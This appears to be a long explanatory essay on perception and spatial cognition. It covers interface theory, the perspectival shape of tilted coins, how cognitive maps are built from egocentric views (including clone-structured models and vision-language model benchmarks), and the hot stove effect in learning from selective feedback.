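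The organisms that win the colour game also leave things out. Green indicates that the payoff is fairly good, but not whether the quantity is above or below 50. The percept would be false only if the organism took it to stand for one particular range. In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), a philosopher observes that the winning strategy still represents payoffs correctly. Hoffman and Prakash accept that percepts carry information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality.

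Selection can favour real errors too. Another comment on the blog describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives more often because it flees sooner. If the animal used this percept only for fleeing, one could argue that it means "run now" and isn't an error. But if the animal also sees its burrow as 20 feet away when it is 30, it may set off too late. The more uses a percept has, the harder it is to explain the error away and the more harm the error is likely to do, though its benefit may still outweigh the harm. The same comment cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which human spatial vision is systematically inaccurate in ways that help people tell things apart.

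Hoffman makes the much broader claim that distance itself may be like the blue of the icon, with nothing corresponding to it in the world. Simulations can't establish this, because they test only whether perception preserves the order of quantities that a programmer put into the simulated world.

The broader claim could also undermine the evidence for it. People learned about evolution by looking at organisms, fossils and beer bottles, which on Hoffman's view are only icons. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that this makes the theory self-defeating. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later defence of Hoffman's approach, also raises this difficulty, since evolutionary theory describes organisms that compete for resources in space and time.

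One possible answer is Universal Darwinism, the idea that natural selection applies to anything that copies itself with variation, whether or not it exists in space. Bagwell argues that this answer faces a fatal dilemma. It also seems to give up too much of Hoffman's evidence. Universal Darwinism implies that strategies with higher payoffs spread, but not that payoffs are highest at intermediate amounts of a resource such as water. Hoffman and colleagues learned that from animals, which die of thirst with too little water and drown in too much.

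Hoffman could instead assume ordinary biology only for the sake of argument, and argue that it undermines our trust in perception. This would be legitimate, and it wouldn't require him to believe in organisms or water. But he would still have to infer that perception is false because it is tuned to payoffs, and that inference fails when an animal needs the same senses for many different goals.

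## Do we see the shape of things or the shape of our view?

An animal's senses work from one place at a time. A person sitting at a table sees a round coin on it at an angle, so the coin fills an elliptical patch of her view. Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about whether such a coin looks round, elliptical or both. The question is whether she represents only the coin and its orientation, or also the outline it has from her chair.

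### The outline and the object

An object's perspectival shape is the outline it projects towards a viewer. If a coin is far enough away, its outline is as wide as the coin, and the height of the outline is the coin's diameter multiplied by the cosine of the angle of tilt. A 2 cm coin tilted by 60° has an outline 2 cm wide and 1 cm tall. A flat ellipse of that size seen head-on has the same outline, as do an ellipse 2 cm wide and 1.41 cm tall tilted by 45° and countless other shapes at other angles.

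People can still usually see that the coin is round. This is an example of shape constancy, the ability to see an object's shape as the same when its image on the retina changes with angle or distance. The visual system can tell the coin from the ellipse by using other evidence, such as shading, the coin's visible rim and the difference between the two eyes' images. *What contributes to our perception of the Shepard Tabletop Illusion?* (2026) measured shape constancy with much of this evidence removed. People looked through a peephole into a dark box at a glowing square on a tilting screen, and the study measured how much the square's apparent shape changed with the tilt.

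Constancy is often imperfect. Green and Schellenberg (2017) report in *Spatial perception* that when Robert Thouless asked people in 1931 what shape a tilted object appeared to have, they typically chose something between its real shape and its outline. A coin tilted by 60° has an outline half as tall as it is wide, so they would typically choose a rounder ellipse.

An object's perspectival shape, the outline it has from a particular viewpoint, depends on the object and the viewpoint, not on anybody's mind. Everyone who looked from the same position would get the same outline. If people do see perspectival shapes, they are seeing a fact about the world, just as someone who correctly says that a pharmacy is "ahead on the left" is stating a fact about where it is.

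### Round, elliptical or both?

According to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* (2021), John Locke would have said that when we look at a tilted coin, we see only a flat oval with various shadows and infer the round coin from it. Bertrand Russell and others later held that the viewer is directly aware of a mental object, called a sense datum, which really is elliptical. But nobody can say where sense data are, and people seem to see the coin's roundness, not just infer it.

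More recent philosophers mostly agree that a tilted coin looks round but disagree about whether it also has an elliptical look. Christopher Peacocke thinks it does, and explains this look as a sensation that accompanies the perception of a round coin. The sensation doesn't represent anything, so it can't contradict the coin's roundness. Critics reply that when a coin tilts, the change seems to be in the coin or its relation to the viewer, not in the viewer's mind.

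Alva Noë holds that the ellipse exists outside the mind. In his view, people see both the coin's real shape and its projection onto a plane at right angles to their line of sight. But such a projection is flat, and solid objects don't look flat. Thouless's results are also awkward for this view, because the shapes people chose were less squashed than the projections.

Susanna Schellenberg avoids flat projections by arguing that people see situation-dependent properties, which are fixed by an object's own properties and circumstances such as the viewer's location. Green and Schellenberg acknowledge that an object has many of these properties, so the view still needs to specify which one makes the coin look elliptical.

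A. D. Smith denies that a tilted penny looks elliptical. He writes that it usually looks just as it is, "round and tilted away from you". Eric Schwitzgebel likewise finds that a tilted coin looks "not elliptical at all, in any sense". Both can accept that a tilted coin looks different from one seen head-on, because its slant is visible, but they deny that tilting it makes it look more like an ellipse.

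Smith and Schwitzgebel still need to explain how people can describe or draw the coin's elliptical outline. Robert Briscoe suggests that people do this by imagining a flat surface that would exactly cover the coin. If so, the ellipse comes from imagination rather than perception.

### Perspective as structure

Lande (2018), in *The Perspectival Character of Perception*, accepts that a tilted coin looks somewhat like a head-on ellipse but denies that people see an elliptical property that the two share. He starts from psychologists' assumption that every perceptual state plays some role in processing information. He then argues that representing the coin as having an elliptical outline would not help the visual system get from the retinal image to the round coin, because the system already works as if light travels in straight lines. Given an elliptical image, it can therefore settle on a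 circle or an ellipse at some angle, but never on a square.

In his dissertation, *Parts of Perception* (2018), Lande compares the visual system to a machine that multiplies by seven. Each turn of a large gear turns a small gear seven times. The number seven is built into the relative sizes of the gears, so a third gear that represented "seven" would be useless.

This is a good argument that an agent can find the coin's shape without representing the outline. But what an agent needs to represent depends on its tasks, and some tasks concern the view itself. Someone deciding whether to move a vase that blocks the television needs to know how much of the screen it covers from the sofa.

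Lande himself thinks the perspective lies in how a perception is put together. He compares perception to a realistic painting. To depict a round coin at an angle, a painter makes an elliptical patch of paint, much like the patch she would make for an ellipse seen head-on. The painting depicts only a round coin, even though the patch is elliptical.

A visual system could work similarly. Suppose it keeps a grid with one cell for each direction from the eye, and each cell records the distance and slant of the surface in that direction. A tilted coin and a head-on ellipse with the same outline would fill the same cells, but with different distances and slants. The viewpoint determines which cells are filled, yet no cell records that the outline is elliptical. David Marr's 2½-D sketch, an influential model of vision, records distances and slants in much this way.

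### Searching for an ellipse

The dispute long relied on what philosophers noticed when they looked at coins. In *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape*, Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020) tried to test it with visual search. People take longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones, and the usual explanation is their shared colour. Similarly, if a tilted coin and a head-on ellipse look partly alike, the coin should slow down a search for the ellipse.

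Participants had to find an elliptical coin, seen head-on, next to a circular coin that was either also head-on or tilted so that its outline matched the ellipse. They took longer when the circular coin was tilted. Henke and Weksler (2023), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, put the difference at around 70 milliseconds, in responses that took roughly 500 to 550 milliseconds.

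Other experiments tested simpler explanations. In one, the researchers varied the height and width of the coins separately from their shape, in case participants were relying on size. In another, they varied the shape of the outlines but kept their proportions the same in all conditions. They also tried squares and trapezoids. The slowing appeared in all of these experiments.

A tilted coin might look elliptical only for an instant, before the visual system has worked out its slant. To test this, the researchers had participants look at the coins for a full second before showing them the numbers they needed to answer. Participants were still slower when the circular coin was tilted.

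The researchers then used real wooden coins, which stayed in front of participants in good light for nearly half an hour. Before the search task, every participant identified all the shapes correctly without time pressure. In the free-viewing experiment, participants found the ellipse 98.4% of the time beside a head-on coin and 97.2% of the time beside a tilted one, but they were again slower beside the tilted coin.

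Paul Linton objected that the tilted coin's real shape might be harder to work out. In 2021, Morales, Bax and Firestone therefore repeated the test with the coins at a distance that earlier research had found best for judging shape with two eyes. This tenth experiment gave the same result.

### What else could slow the search?

Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, argued that the experiments provide no evidence about perspective at all. One of their objections concerns accuracy, which the 2020 paper had reported only as an average over both conditions. They calculated it separately for each:

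| Experiment | Correct beside a head-on coin | Correct beside a tilted coin |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Images with motion | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| One-second delay | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Wooden coins | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Wooden coins, free viewing | 98.4% | 97.2% |

Experiments with more slowing also tended to have a larger loss of sensitivity (a correlation of 0.91). Burge and Burge concluded that participants were sometimes confused about the shapes, although the 2020 paper described the participants as "not confused at all".

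In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone (2023) replied that if the two coins look alike, people should be both slower and less accurate. The results would be hard to interpret only if people had been slower but more accurate, because they might then have been taking more care.

The reply is right, but the errors still matter. With the wooden coins and free viewing, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 2.8%. If people sometimes mistook the tilted coin for the ellipse, they may have been slow on other trials because they nearly made the same mistake. The slowing is therefore not clear evidence that the coin still looks elliptical once a person has fully recognized it as round.

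Burge and Burge also object that tilting a coin changes more than its outline. Its rim becomes visible, and its shading and highlights change. Without any of these differences, nobody could tell the tilted coin from the ellipse, so they consider the experiments impossible to control. Morales and Firestone give two convincing replies. The first is that a visible rim helps people reject the coin, so these differences should have made the search easier, but it was harder. The second is that such a strict standard would rule out much accepted research on vision.

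A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that participants might be slower when the circular coin is tilted because they have worse evidence, not because the coins look alike. They can find the ellipse from the outlines alone when the circular coin is head-on, but when it is tilted, the outlines match, and they have to use shading, the rim and other cues that Burge and Burge consider weaker.

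Morales and Firestone call this perhaps the strongest of the objections. They answer that participants had plenty of time and good evidence in the experiments with the one-second delay and the wooden coins, and that a round outline doesn't prove an object is round, because a tilted ellipse can also have one. But participants who were always looking for a head-on ellipse could have learned to trust the outline anyway. Even after half an hour with the wooden coins, someone may still rely on outlines when she has to answer in half a second.

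Even if this objection is right, the outline still affects the search. Participants wanted to know only the coins' real shapes, but a feature of their view affected how quickly they found the right one.

The remaining dispute is partly about words. Burge and Burge read the 2020 paper as proposing a new entity between the coin and the retinal image. They argued that no experiment on people could reveal such an entity, because the distance between the lens and the retina is fixed in the human eye, so the outline and its retinal image always vary together. In their account, the visual system senses the shape of the retinal image and uses it to estimate the coin's shape and slant, but people perceive only the coin's shape and slant.

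Morales and Firestone answer that they never proposed such an entity. They claim only that the two coins share some aspect of their appearance, whatever the reason. Burge and Burge accept this much, since they write that a tilted circle appears circular in one sense and elliptical in another. Smith and Schwitzgebel deny that the coins share any such aspect.

Burge and Burge accept that people perceive some properties that depend on the viewpoint, such as slant and distance, but they explicitly deny that people perceive the outline. Like Lande, they think the ellipse belongs to how people represent the coin, not to what they represent. Cheng, Lin and Wu (2022) therefore go too far in *Perspectival Shapes Are Viewpoint-Dependent Relational Properties* when they conclude that the two sides have much the same theory.

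Cheng and colleagues usefully distinguish three questions: whether the coin looks elliptical, whether the visual system represents an ellipse, and whether it does so consciously. Search times are better evidence about the visual system than about how the coin looks.

### Slower search without an elliptical look

Henke and Weksler explain the slowing without assuming that the coin looks elliptical. They rely on a standard model of visual search, in which the visual system first screens the whole scene for likely targets. The person then attends to these candidates one at a time until she finds the target. If the screening uses outlines, it rules out a head-on coin but lets through a tilted one along with the ellipse, so the person has two candidates to check instead of one, which takes longer. Since the screening can be unconscious, Smith could accept this explanation and still say that the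 coin simply looks round.

They cite a 2005 experiment by Ansorge and Neumann as evidence that unconscious screening can have such effects. A shape flashed, and the search display replaced it so quickly that participants didn't consciously see it. Participants found the target faster if the unseen shape had been in the same place, and more slowly if it had been elsewhere. The difference was about 70 milliseconds, similar to the difference with the coins. It disappeared when new instructions made the shape irrelevant to the task, so the unseen shape had an effect only when it resembled what people were looking for.

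Henke and Weksler also question whether search times measure how alike things look. In a 2010 study by Lindsey and colleagues, participants searched for a pale target among white items and items in a stronger shade of the target's colour. They spotted pale red targets much faster than other pale targets, even though people judged all the pale colours equally similar to their stronger shades. Similarity may still slow a search, but something else evidently affects it too.

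The one-second delay doesn't settle the matter. Participants usually found the ellipse in about half a second, so they could have found it during the delay and then waited for the numbers. Since they were still slower when the ellipse was beside the tilted coin, they may have looked again once the numbers appeared. Any unconscious screening could then have started again, because both coins were still in view. A second is also long enough to imagine the outline, as Briscoe suggests.

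Henke and Weksler admit that they have no independent evidence that the screening uses outlines. They don't claim to have shown that the effect is unconscious, only that their explanation is at least as plausible as one that appeals to an elliptical look. Given that alternative, the slower search in these experiments can't show that anyone experiences an ellipse. The experiments are good evidence that the visual system keeps information about the outline and that this information affects what people do.

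Imperfect shape constancy could also explain some of the slowing. If people see a tilted coin as slightly squashed, they are misperceiving the coin itself, and it will resemble an ellipse whether or not they see its outline. *How small changes to one eye's retinal image* (2024) describes experiments in which slightly altering the image in one eye changed the apparent shape of a familiar object. With real objects, the shapes people perceived didn't fit the slants they perceived, which suggests that slant can affect apparent shape without their noticing. Viewing the coins from the best distance, as in the 2021 experiment, should reduce such errors, but there is little evidence that constancy is perfect under any conditions.

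To distinguish between these explanations, Henke and Weksler suggest showing tilted coins so that people don't consciously see them. If the coins no longer slowed the search but other unseen shapes did, it would be more plausible that tilted coins look elliptical.

Morales and Firestone propose a test that could help decide between Noë and Lande. When people glimpse a red square and a green triangle, they sometimes report a green square, because the visual system has attached a colour to the wrong object. If the elliptical look of a tilted coin is a feature that people perceive, as Noë thinks, it might also become attached to a neighbouring object. If it comes only from how the perception of the coin is structured, as Lande thinks, this probably wouldn't happen.

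## How is a map of the world built from first-person views?

Someone sitting in a chair sees a coin's position in an egocentric frame, which is centred on her. That position is out of date as soon as she stands up. If she wants to find the coin again after moving, it helps to know its position in an allocentric frame, which is fixed to the room.

### From a view to a place on the map

Suppose an agent is two units east and one unit north of a map's origin, at (2, 1). It faces north and sees a landmark three units ahead and one unit to the right. Ahead is north and right is east, so the landmark is at (2 + 1, 1 + 3), or (3, 4).

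If the agent had the same view while facing east, three units ahead would be three units east and one unit to the right would be one unit south. The landmark would then be at (5, 0). In general, the agent has to rotate what it sees by its heading and then add its own location. For an agent at $(x_0, y_0)$ whose heading is $\theta$ degrees clockwise from north, a landmark $f$ units ahead and $r$ units to the right is at

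$$x = x_0 + f\sin\theta + r\cos\theta, \qquad y = y_0 + f\cos\theta - r\sin\theta$$

To act on the map, the agent does the same calculation in reverse. Suppose it is at (2, 1), facing east, and wants to reach (3, 4). It subtracts its own location from the goal's, which gives one unit east and three north. It then rotates the result to match its heading, which puts the goal one unit ahead and three to the left.

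An animal has to do more than one rotation. *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* points out that the brain has separate egocentric frames for the eyes, the head and the trunk, and each can point a different way.

An error in the agent's location shifts everything it maps by the same amount, but an error in its heading shifts things more the further away they are. Suppose the agent thinks it is facing north when it is facing 10° east of north. It puts the landmark at (3, 4), about 0.55 units from its true position. A landmark ten times as far away would be 5.5 units out of place. If the agent now walks ten units straight ahead, it will think it is at (2, 11) when it is near (3.7, 10.8), and this location error will also shift everything it maps from there.

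If an agent's heading is wrong by the same 10° throughout, its whole map is rotated but the distances between landmarks are correct, so the agent may never notice. But if it adds to a map it made before the error, a church it has already mapped will appear in a second place. An agent that recognizes the church can use the mismatch to correct its heading.

### Cells for place and direction

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" to explain how rats behaved in mazes. According to *The hippocampus as a generative model*, rats that had explored a maze could work out shortcuts to a reward and find new routes when old ones were blocked. Tolman suggested that the brain has a world model that includes routes the animal has never taken.

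John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky later found the first neural evidence for such a map in the hippocampus of rats, where some cells fire mainly when the animal is in one particular area. These are called place cells. Researchers have since found several other kinds of cell that seem to track location or direction, mostly by recording from rats:

| Cell | Where researchers found it | When it fires |
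|---|---|---|
| Place cell | Hippocampus | The animal is in one particular area |
| Grid cell | Medial entorhinal cortex | The animal is at any of many points that form a triangular lattice |
| Head-direction cell | Several regions, including the thalamus | The animal's head points in one particular direction |
| Border cell | Medial entorhinal cortex | The animal is next to a wall or other boundary |
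| Centre-bearing cell | Postrhinal cortex | The walls or centre of the enclosure are at one particular angle to the animal's heading |

Together, these cells carry the information needed for the conversion. Centre-bearing cells give an egocentric view of the surroundings, head-direction cells give the heading, and place and grid cells give the animal's location. Place, grid and head-direction cells keep firing at their preferred locations or directions in the dark, which suggests that the brain uses the animal's own movements to update these signals. If an experimenter rotates a prominent landmark, the preferred locations and directions often rotate with it, as expected if the brain uses familiar landmarks to correct its heading.

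Place cells are affected by more than location. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, notes that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky already knew this, although much of the research over the next twenty years tried to explain the cells' firing by location alone.

How the brain combines the egocentric and allocentric signals is still unknown, but LaChance, Gross and colleagues showed in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025) that the two can become misaligned. They trained four rats to visit an unmarked spot in a square enclosure. Visiting the spot made food fall at random places. The only prominent landmark was a white card on the south wall. When the researchers moved the card 90° to a neighbouring wall, direction-sensitive cells in the postrhinal cortex shifted their preferred directions by 51° to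 63° on average. Grid, border and head-direction cells in and next to the entorhinal cortex didn't shift, and the rats mostly kept going to the correct spot.

### Could the map be egocentric after all?

Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, argues that the brain may have no allocentric frame independent of egocentric ones. When people seem to use one, they may be imagining the object turned to line up with themselves, imagining themselves somewhere else, following a learned rule, or recognizing a familiar scene.

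One of Filimon's examples is a house with a window to the left of the door. From inside the house, the window is to the right of the door, so the relation depends on the viewer's position as well as on the two objects. Another example is a map of Germany printed upside down. Even with the compass directions marked, most people find it harder to point towards Moscow, presumably because they first have to turn the map the right way up in their heads.

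These examples don't show that every spatial relation depends on the viewer. "Left" and "right" do, but the window is the same distance from the door whichever side of the wall the viewer is on. Filimon considers a similar case, in which someone has to pick out the square key that is next to a small round one, and says the person recognizes the round key and follows a rule. But following the rule requires registering which square key is nearer to the round one. The upside-down map shows only that converting between frames takes effort, which would also be true if people had allocentric maps.

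An experiment with 96 students gives Filimon some support. Ruotolo, Iachini and colleagues (2016), in *Frames of reference and categorical/coordinate spatial relations*, had them memorize three objects or drawings on a desk and then answer questions with their eyes closed. Overall, the students got 87% of egocentric questions right and 79% of allocentric ones. With solid objects, they were right 91% of the time about which was nearest to or furthest from themselves, but only 71% of the time when the distance was from another object. They did much better on what was to the left or right of another object, with 86% right. Since they hadn't moved, they could answer that question from their own point of view, as Filimon would expect. Still, 71% is well above the 50% expected from guessing between the two remaining objects, so they remembered something about the distances between objects.

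Filimon's reading of place cells is harder to dismiss. A place cell that fires near a door may indicate only that the animal is by the door, not where the door is relative to the window. Filimon points out that in mazes where rats plan routes, many place cells fire only when the rat passes in one direction. In bats, the area in which a place cell fires is small just after an echolocation call and then becomes more diffuse. Neither finding is what one would expect of a fixed map. Filimon also cites Andrew Bennett's argument that animals could take apparent shortcuts without a map, by tracking their own movements or by recognizing a familiar landmark from a new angle and heading for it.

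The experiment with the white card is evidence against the idea that the entorhinal cells were just recognizing a view, because they kept their preferences when the view changed. But the researchers always put the rats into the enclosure at the same place, facing north, so the rats could have kept track of their own movements from there.

Other evidence comes from macaques. *Hippocampal spatial view cells for memory and navigation* describes cells in the hippocampus that respond to the place a monkey is looking at. To find out which frame of reference these cells use, Janet Feigenbaum and Edmund Rolls moved the monkey and a video screen relative to each other and around the room. Some of the cells used an allocentric frame. Unlike Filimon's "I'm by the door", such a cell indicates a place other than the animal's own, but it still doesn't relate one landmark to another.

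The firing of any single cell might not encode those relations. In a 2021 experiment by Éléonore Duvelle and colleagues, rats moved through four connected rooms whose doors could be locked. The rats changed their routes when doors were locked, but their place cells kept firing in the same places. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, suggest that the firing of place cells indicates where the animal is, while the connections between the cells store which places lead to which. On this view, the hippocampus represents both the animal's location and the map, but recordings of single cells show only the location.

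### How memory separates places that look alike

Raju and colleagues' suggestion comes from a model that learns a map without using coordinates. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*. Its input is a series of observations and the actions taken between them, but the actions are labeled with arbitrary numbers. Nothing in the input indicates, for example, that action 0 means "move north".

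Suppose the learner has experienced two sequences, A → C → E and B → C → D. If it remembers only its latest observation, it can't tell after C whether to expect D or E. Having two internal states for C, called clones, solves this. One clone follows A and leads to E, and the other follows B and leads to D.

The paired ring, with doors at cells 1 and 2 and walls at cells 3 and 4, shows how a robot can use clones to build a map. When the robot moves clockwise, a door that follows a wall is always cell 1, and a door that follows another door is always cell 2. With two clones for "door" and two for "wall", the robot can learn that a forward step leads from each clone to the next, and from the fourth back to the first. It then has a map of four places, without having been told how many there were or that they formed a ring. On the alternating ring, where opposite cells are indistinguishable, the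 robot would have no reason to use two clones for either reading.

In the full model, the designers give each observation a fixed number of clones. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of moving between clones to make the observations it has received more likely. George and colleagues tested the model on a room with 48 locations but only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the connections between the clones reproduced the room's layout. The model couldn't have done this by memorizing the walk, because long sequences rarely repeated.

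It also learned the layout of an empty room of six by eight locations, where only the places near the walls looked different from the rest. In an empty room of nine by eleven locations, it failed to distinguish a few places in the middle, because it would have had to remember many identical observations since it last saw a wall.

Raju and colleagues gave the model first-person views that varied with which of four directions the agent was facing. At each location, the model learned one clone for each direction. If an experimenter marks on a floor plan where a clone is active, the result looks like the record of a place cell. The agent itself has no floor plan and can plan a route without one, by searching the connections between clones for a series of actions that leads to its goal. If the way is blocked, it removes that connection and searches again.

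The agent can even take a shortcut through a place it has never been. Raju and colleagues moved it to a second room with the same shape but different observations, and let it keep the connections it had learned in the first. After walking only around the edge of the new room, it found the shortest route through the middle. This was possible because the rooms had the same layout, so the result doesn't show how an animal could take a shortcut through somewhere entirely unfamiliar.

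The model supports Filimon in one respect, since everything in the map comes from egocentric views and actions. Filimon allows that the brain may derive allocentric locations from egocentric ones, but doubts that it represents them explicitly. A clone map has no coordinates, and its states may depend on which way the agent faces. But its connections store how places relate to each other even when the agent is somewhere else, so it does most of what an allocentric map is for.

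Heading also matters when two rooms look alike. Raju and colleagues trained the model on two identical rooms joined by a corridor, and the same clones became active in both, as place cells do in rats. When one room was turned to face the other way, different place cells became active in each room in rats, but the model still used the same clones for both. Adding a signal for the agent's absolute heading let the model distinguish the rooms. The rats may have had such a signal from keeping track of their turns.

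Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, tracked how the brains of 11 mice learned to separate places that look alike. Each mouse ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor to get water, which was in a nearer zone on some runs and a further one on others. A pattern on the wall near the start showed which zone had the water. The rest of the corridor looked the same on both kinds of run and included several identical grey stretches.

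The researchers recorded thousands of cells in each mouse's hippocampus for days or weeks. At first, cells that were active in one grey stretch were often active in the others too. As the mice learned, the activity for different grey stretches became almost unrelated. The activity for the same stretch on the two kinds of run also became almost unrelated, except at the beginning of the corridor, where the mouse had not yet seen the pattern and so couldn't know which kind of run it was on.

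On average, the grey stretches within a run separated from each other first, then the two versions of the stretch before the further zone, and finally the two versions of the stretch before the nearer zone. Of the models that Sun and colleagues tried, only the clone model consistently reproduced this order. Transformers predicted the next observation accurately but didn't separate the look-alike places in this way unless their training explicitly encouraged it, so good prediction evidently doesn't require the kind of map that mice form.

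### Can machines work out a layout from a few views?

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have to answer questions about photographs without moving around the scene. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 older, openly available models a card with characters such as "81", with a toy monkey on the other side, and asked what the monkey saw. The expected answer was the text turned by 180°, "18". Only 9% of answers were correct, and 76% gave the text as the camera saw it. The question is strange, though, because a monkey behind an upright card would see the back of the card.

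*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clearer test, which doctors use to detect damage to the hippocampus. The model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks and has to find the same landscape among four new pictures. The colours and lighting always change, and in most trials the viewpoint does too. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but 31% of the time when it changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 39% of the time when the viewpoint changed, and guessing would score 25%. The only human participant scored 82%.

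These two models did retain some of the layout. When Frey replaced the wrong options with landscapes whose peaks were arranged less like those in the right one, their scores rose to 55% and 85%. In the original trials, the human usually erred by picking the landscape most like the right one, but the models' mistakes showed no such pattern.

Two other tests from autumn 2026 found similar gaps. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests predictions about spatial layouts, including what happens when a whole scene rotates. *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports results on City-Cube, a test with views of cities, in which some questions require taking another perspective. But *FlowBench* (2026), which tests whether models can update a scene in imagination, found that the much newer GPT-6 Astra did better than people on real scenes:

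| Test | Best score reported for a model | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Frey, changed viewpoint | 39% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 82% (one person) |
| *SpaceCast-Bench* | 58% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 87% |
| City-Cube, perspective taking | 52% | 87% |
| *FlowBench*, which objects are closer or to the left | 94% (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% |
| *FlowBench*, which objects are within a given distance | 86% (GPT-6 Astra) | 71% |

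The people and models in *FlowBench* answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but people did better than every untrained model on simulated scenes. The low scores in the first three rows come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and may not hold for the newest models, whose results are still uneven. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 95% on 12 left-or-right questions but only 57% on questions about which way an object was facing, though there were just six of these.

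A model can score well without combining its views. If two photographs of a room show the same three chairs, a model can count them correctly from either one. But if one shows chairs A, B and C and the other shows C and D, it has to recognize that C is the same chair in both. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared these cases. GPT-5.5 counted correctly 70% of the time when both views showed the same objects, but 38.5% of the time when each view showed something the other didn't. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the 12 models, fell from 81.5% to 50%.

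The researchers also added an object to one of the two photographs and asked the models whether both could still show the same scene. The answer was yes if the object was somewhere the other camera couldn't see. All 12 models scored between 47% and 56%, and guessing would give 50%. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 93% when asked which of two objects was closer to a third, so it could answer some questions about the layout well.

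Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S-Mind*, looked inside a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to find out where the process fails. The model had recorded each view but had hardly joined the views together. From its internal activity, they could recover the correct positions in space of 61% of the points in the first image, but only 11% of the points in the other images, which have to be placed relative to the first camera.

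The model also had trouble with rotation. When a question asked how two objects were arranged from another viewpoint, the model's activity usually contained their arrangement from the camera's viewpoint. When the researchers rotated that arrangement themselves, the result was right 95% of the time. When they looked for an arrangement that the model had already rotated, they found the right one only 33% to 47% of the time, depending on when they looked. Ordinary training on spatial questions improved the model's answers much more than it improved either step.

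Fu and colleagues then trained models to place all the views in one frame and to rotate the result whenever their reasoning moved to a new viewpoint. The share of points the models could recover from the other images rose to 65%, and they located points correctly from a new viewpoint 82% of the time. The best model averaged 74% on four tests of spatial reasoning, about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

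## Why can learning from one's own experience leave one wrong?

The clone model of George and colleagues learned its map from a random walk, which took it everywhere regardless of what was there. Animals and people rarely explore like that. They return to places where something good happened and avoid places where something bad did, so their beliefs affect what they find out next. Their feedback is selective, meaning they see outcomes only for the options they try. This can leave a learner with false beliefs even if it remembers everything and averages its data correctly.

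### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the same pattern in people and organizations the "hot stove effect". They argued that ordinary learning could produce what looks like a dislike of risk or change.

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. A learner keeps trying it until the average of its payoffs so far is negative, and then stops for good. Eight learners with three opportunities each, whose luck covers every case in proportion, end up like this:

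| Learners | Payoffs | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four | −1, then stop | −1 |
| One | +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| One | +1, +1, −1 | 1/3 |
| One | +1, −1, +1 | 1/3 |
| One | +1, −1, −1, then stop | −1/3 |

Five of the eight have stopped, and the mean of the eight estimates is −1/3. With unlimited opportunities, every learner would eventually stop, because a series of fair bets sooner or later takes the total below zero. The mean estimate would then be about −0.57.

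The sixteen payoffs in the table are unbiased, with eight of each kind, so anyone who pooled them would get the right answer. But unlucky learners stop trying the option early, so they get no new payoffs to offset the bad ones. Learners who overrate the option keep trying it and discover their mistake. If another option always paid exactly 0, most of these learners would end up preferring it to the gamble, although the two are worth the same on average and none of the learners dislikes risk.

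A learner doesn't have to give up completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another. In his calculation, a learner sees $k$ payoffs with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. It then takes $h$ more if their average is positive and only $l$ more if it is negative. If the payoffs follow a bell curve, the mean of the final averages is

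$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

If learners get two payoffs at first, then ten more when the average of those two is positive but only one more when it is negative, the bias is −0.141 for a standard deviation of 1, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. On average, ten new payoffs shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, while one new payoff shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and fades as the learner collects more of them.

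Learners who use Bayes' rule can still underrate an option, even though the rule gives less weight to small samples. Denrell proved that such learners are right on average if they begin with the correct probabilities for how good options tend to be. Yet when these probabilities and the payoffs follow bell curves, most of the learners end up rating their option below the average for all such options. Those who start well collect plenty of data, which brings many of their ratings back down, while those who start badly collect little, so few of their ratings recover. The minority with high ratings are further from the average, so their ratings offset the low ones.

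Laboratory evidence is mixed. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, call the effect with a single option "surprisingly difficult to produce". One reason may be that people know information is valuable. In their experiment, participants tried more options early on when that was the only way to learn about them.

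### Bad first impressions

Denrell had already applied the idea to people's impressions of each other in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). People usually see more of those they like, so they have fewer chances to correct a bad first impression than a good one. Bad impressions therefore last longer, except when people have to keep meeting.

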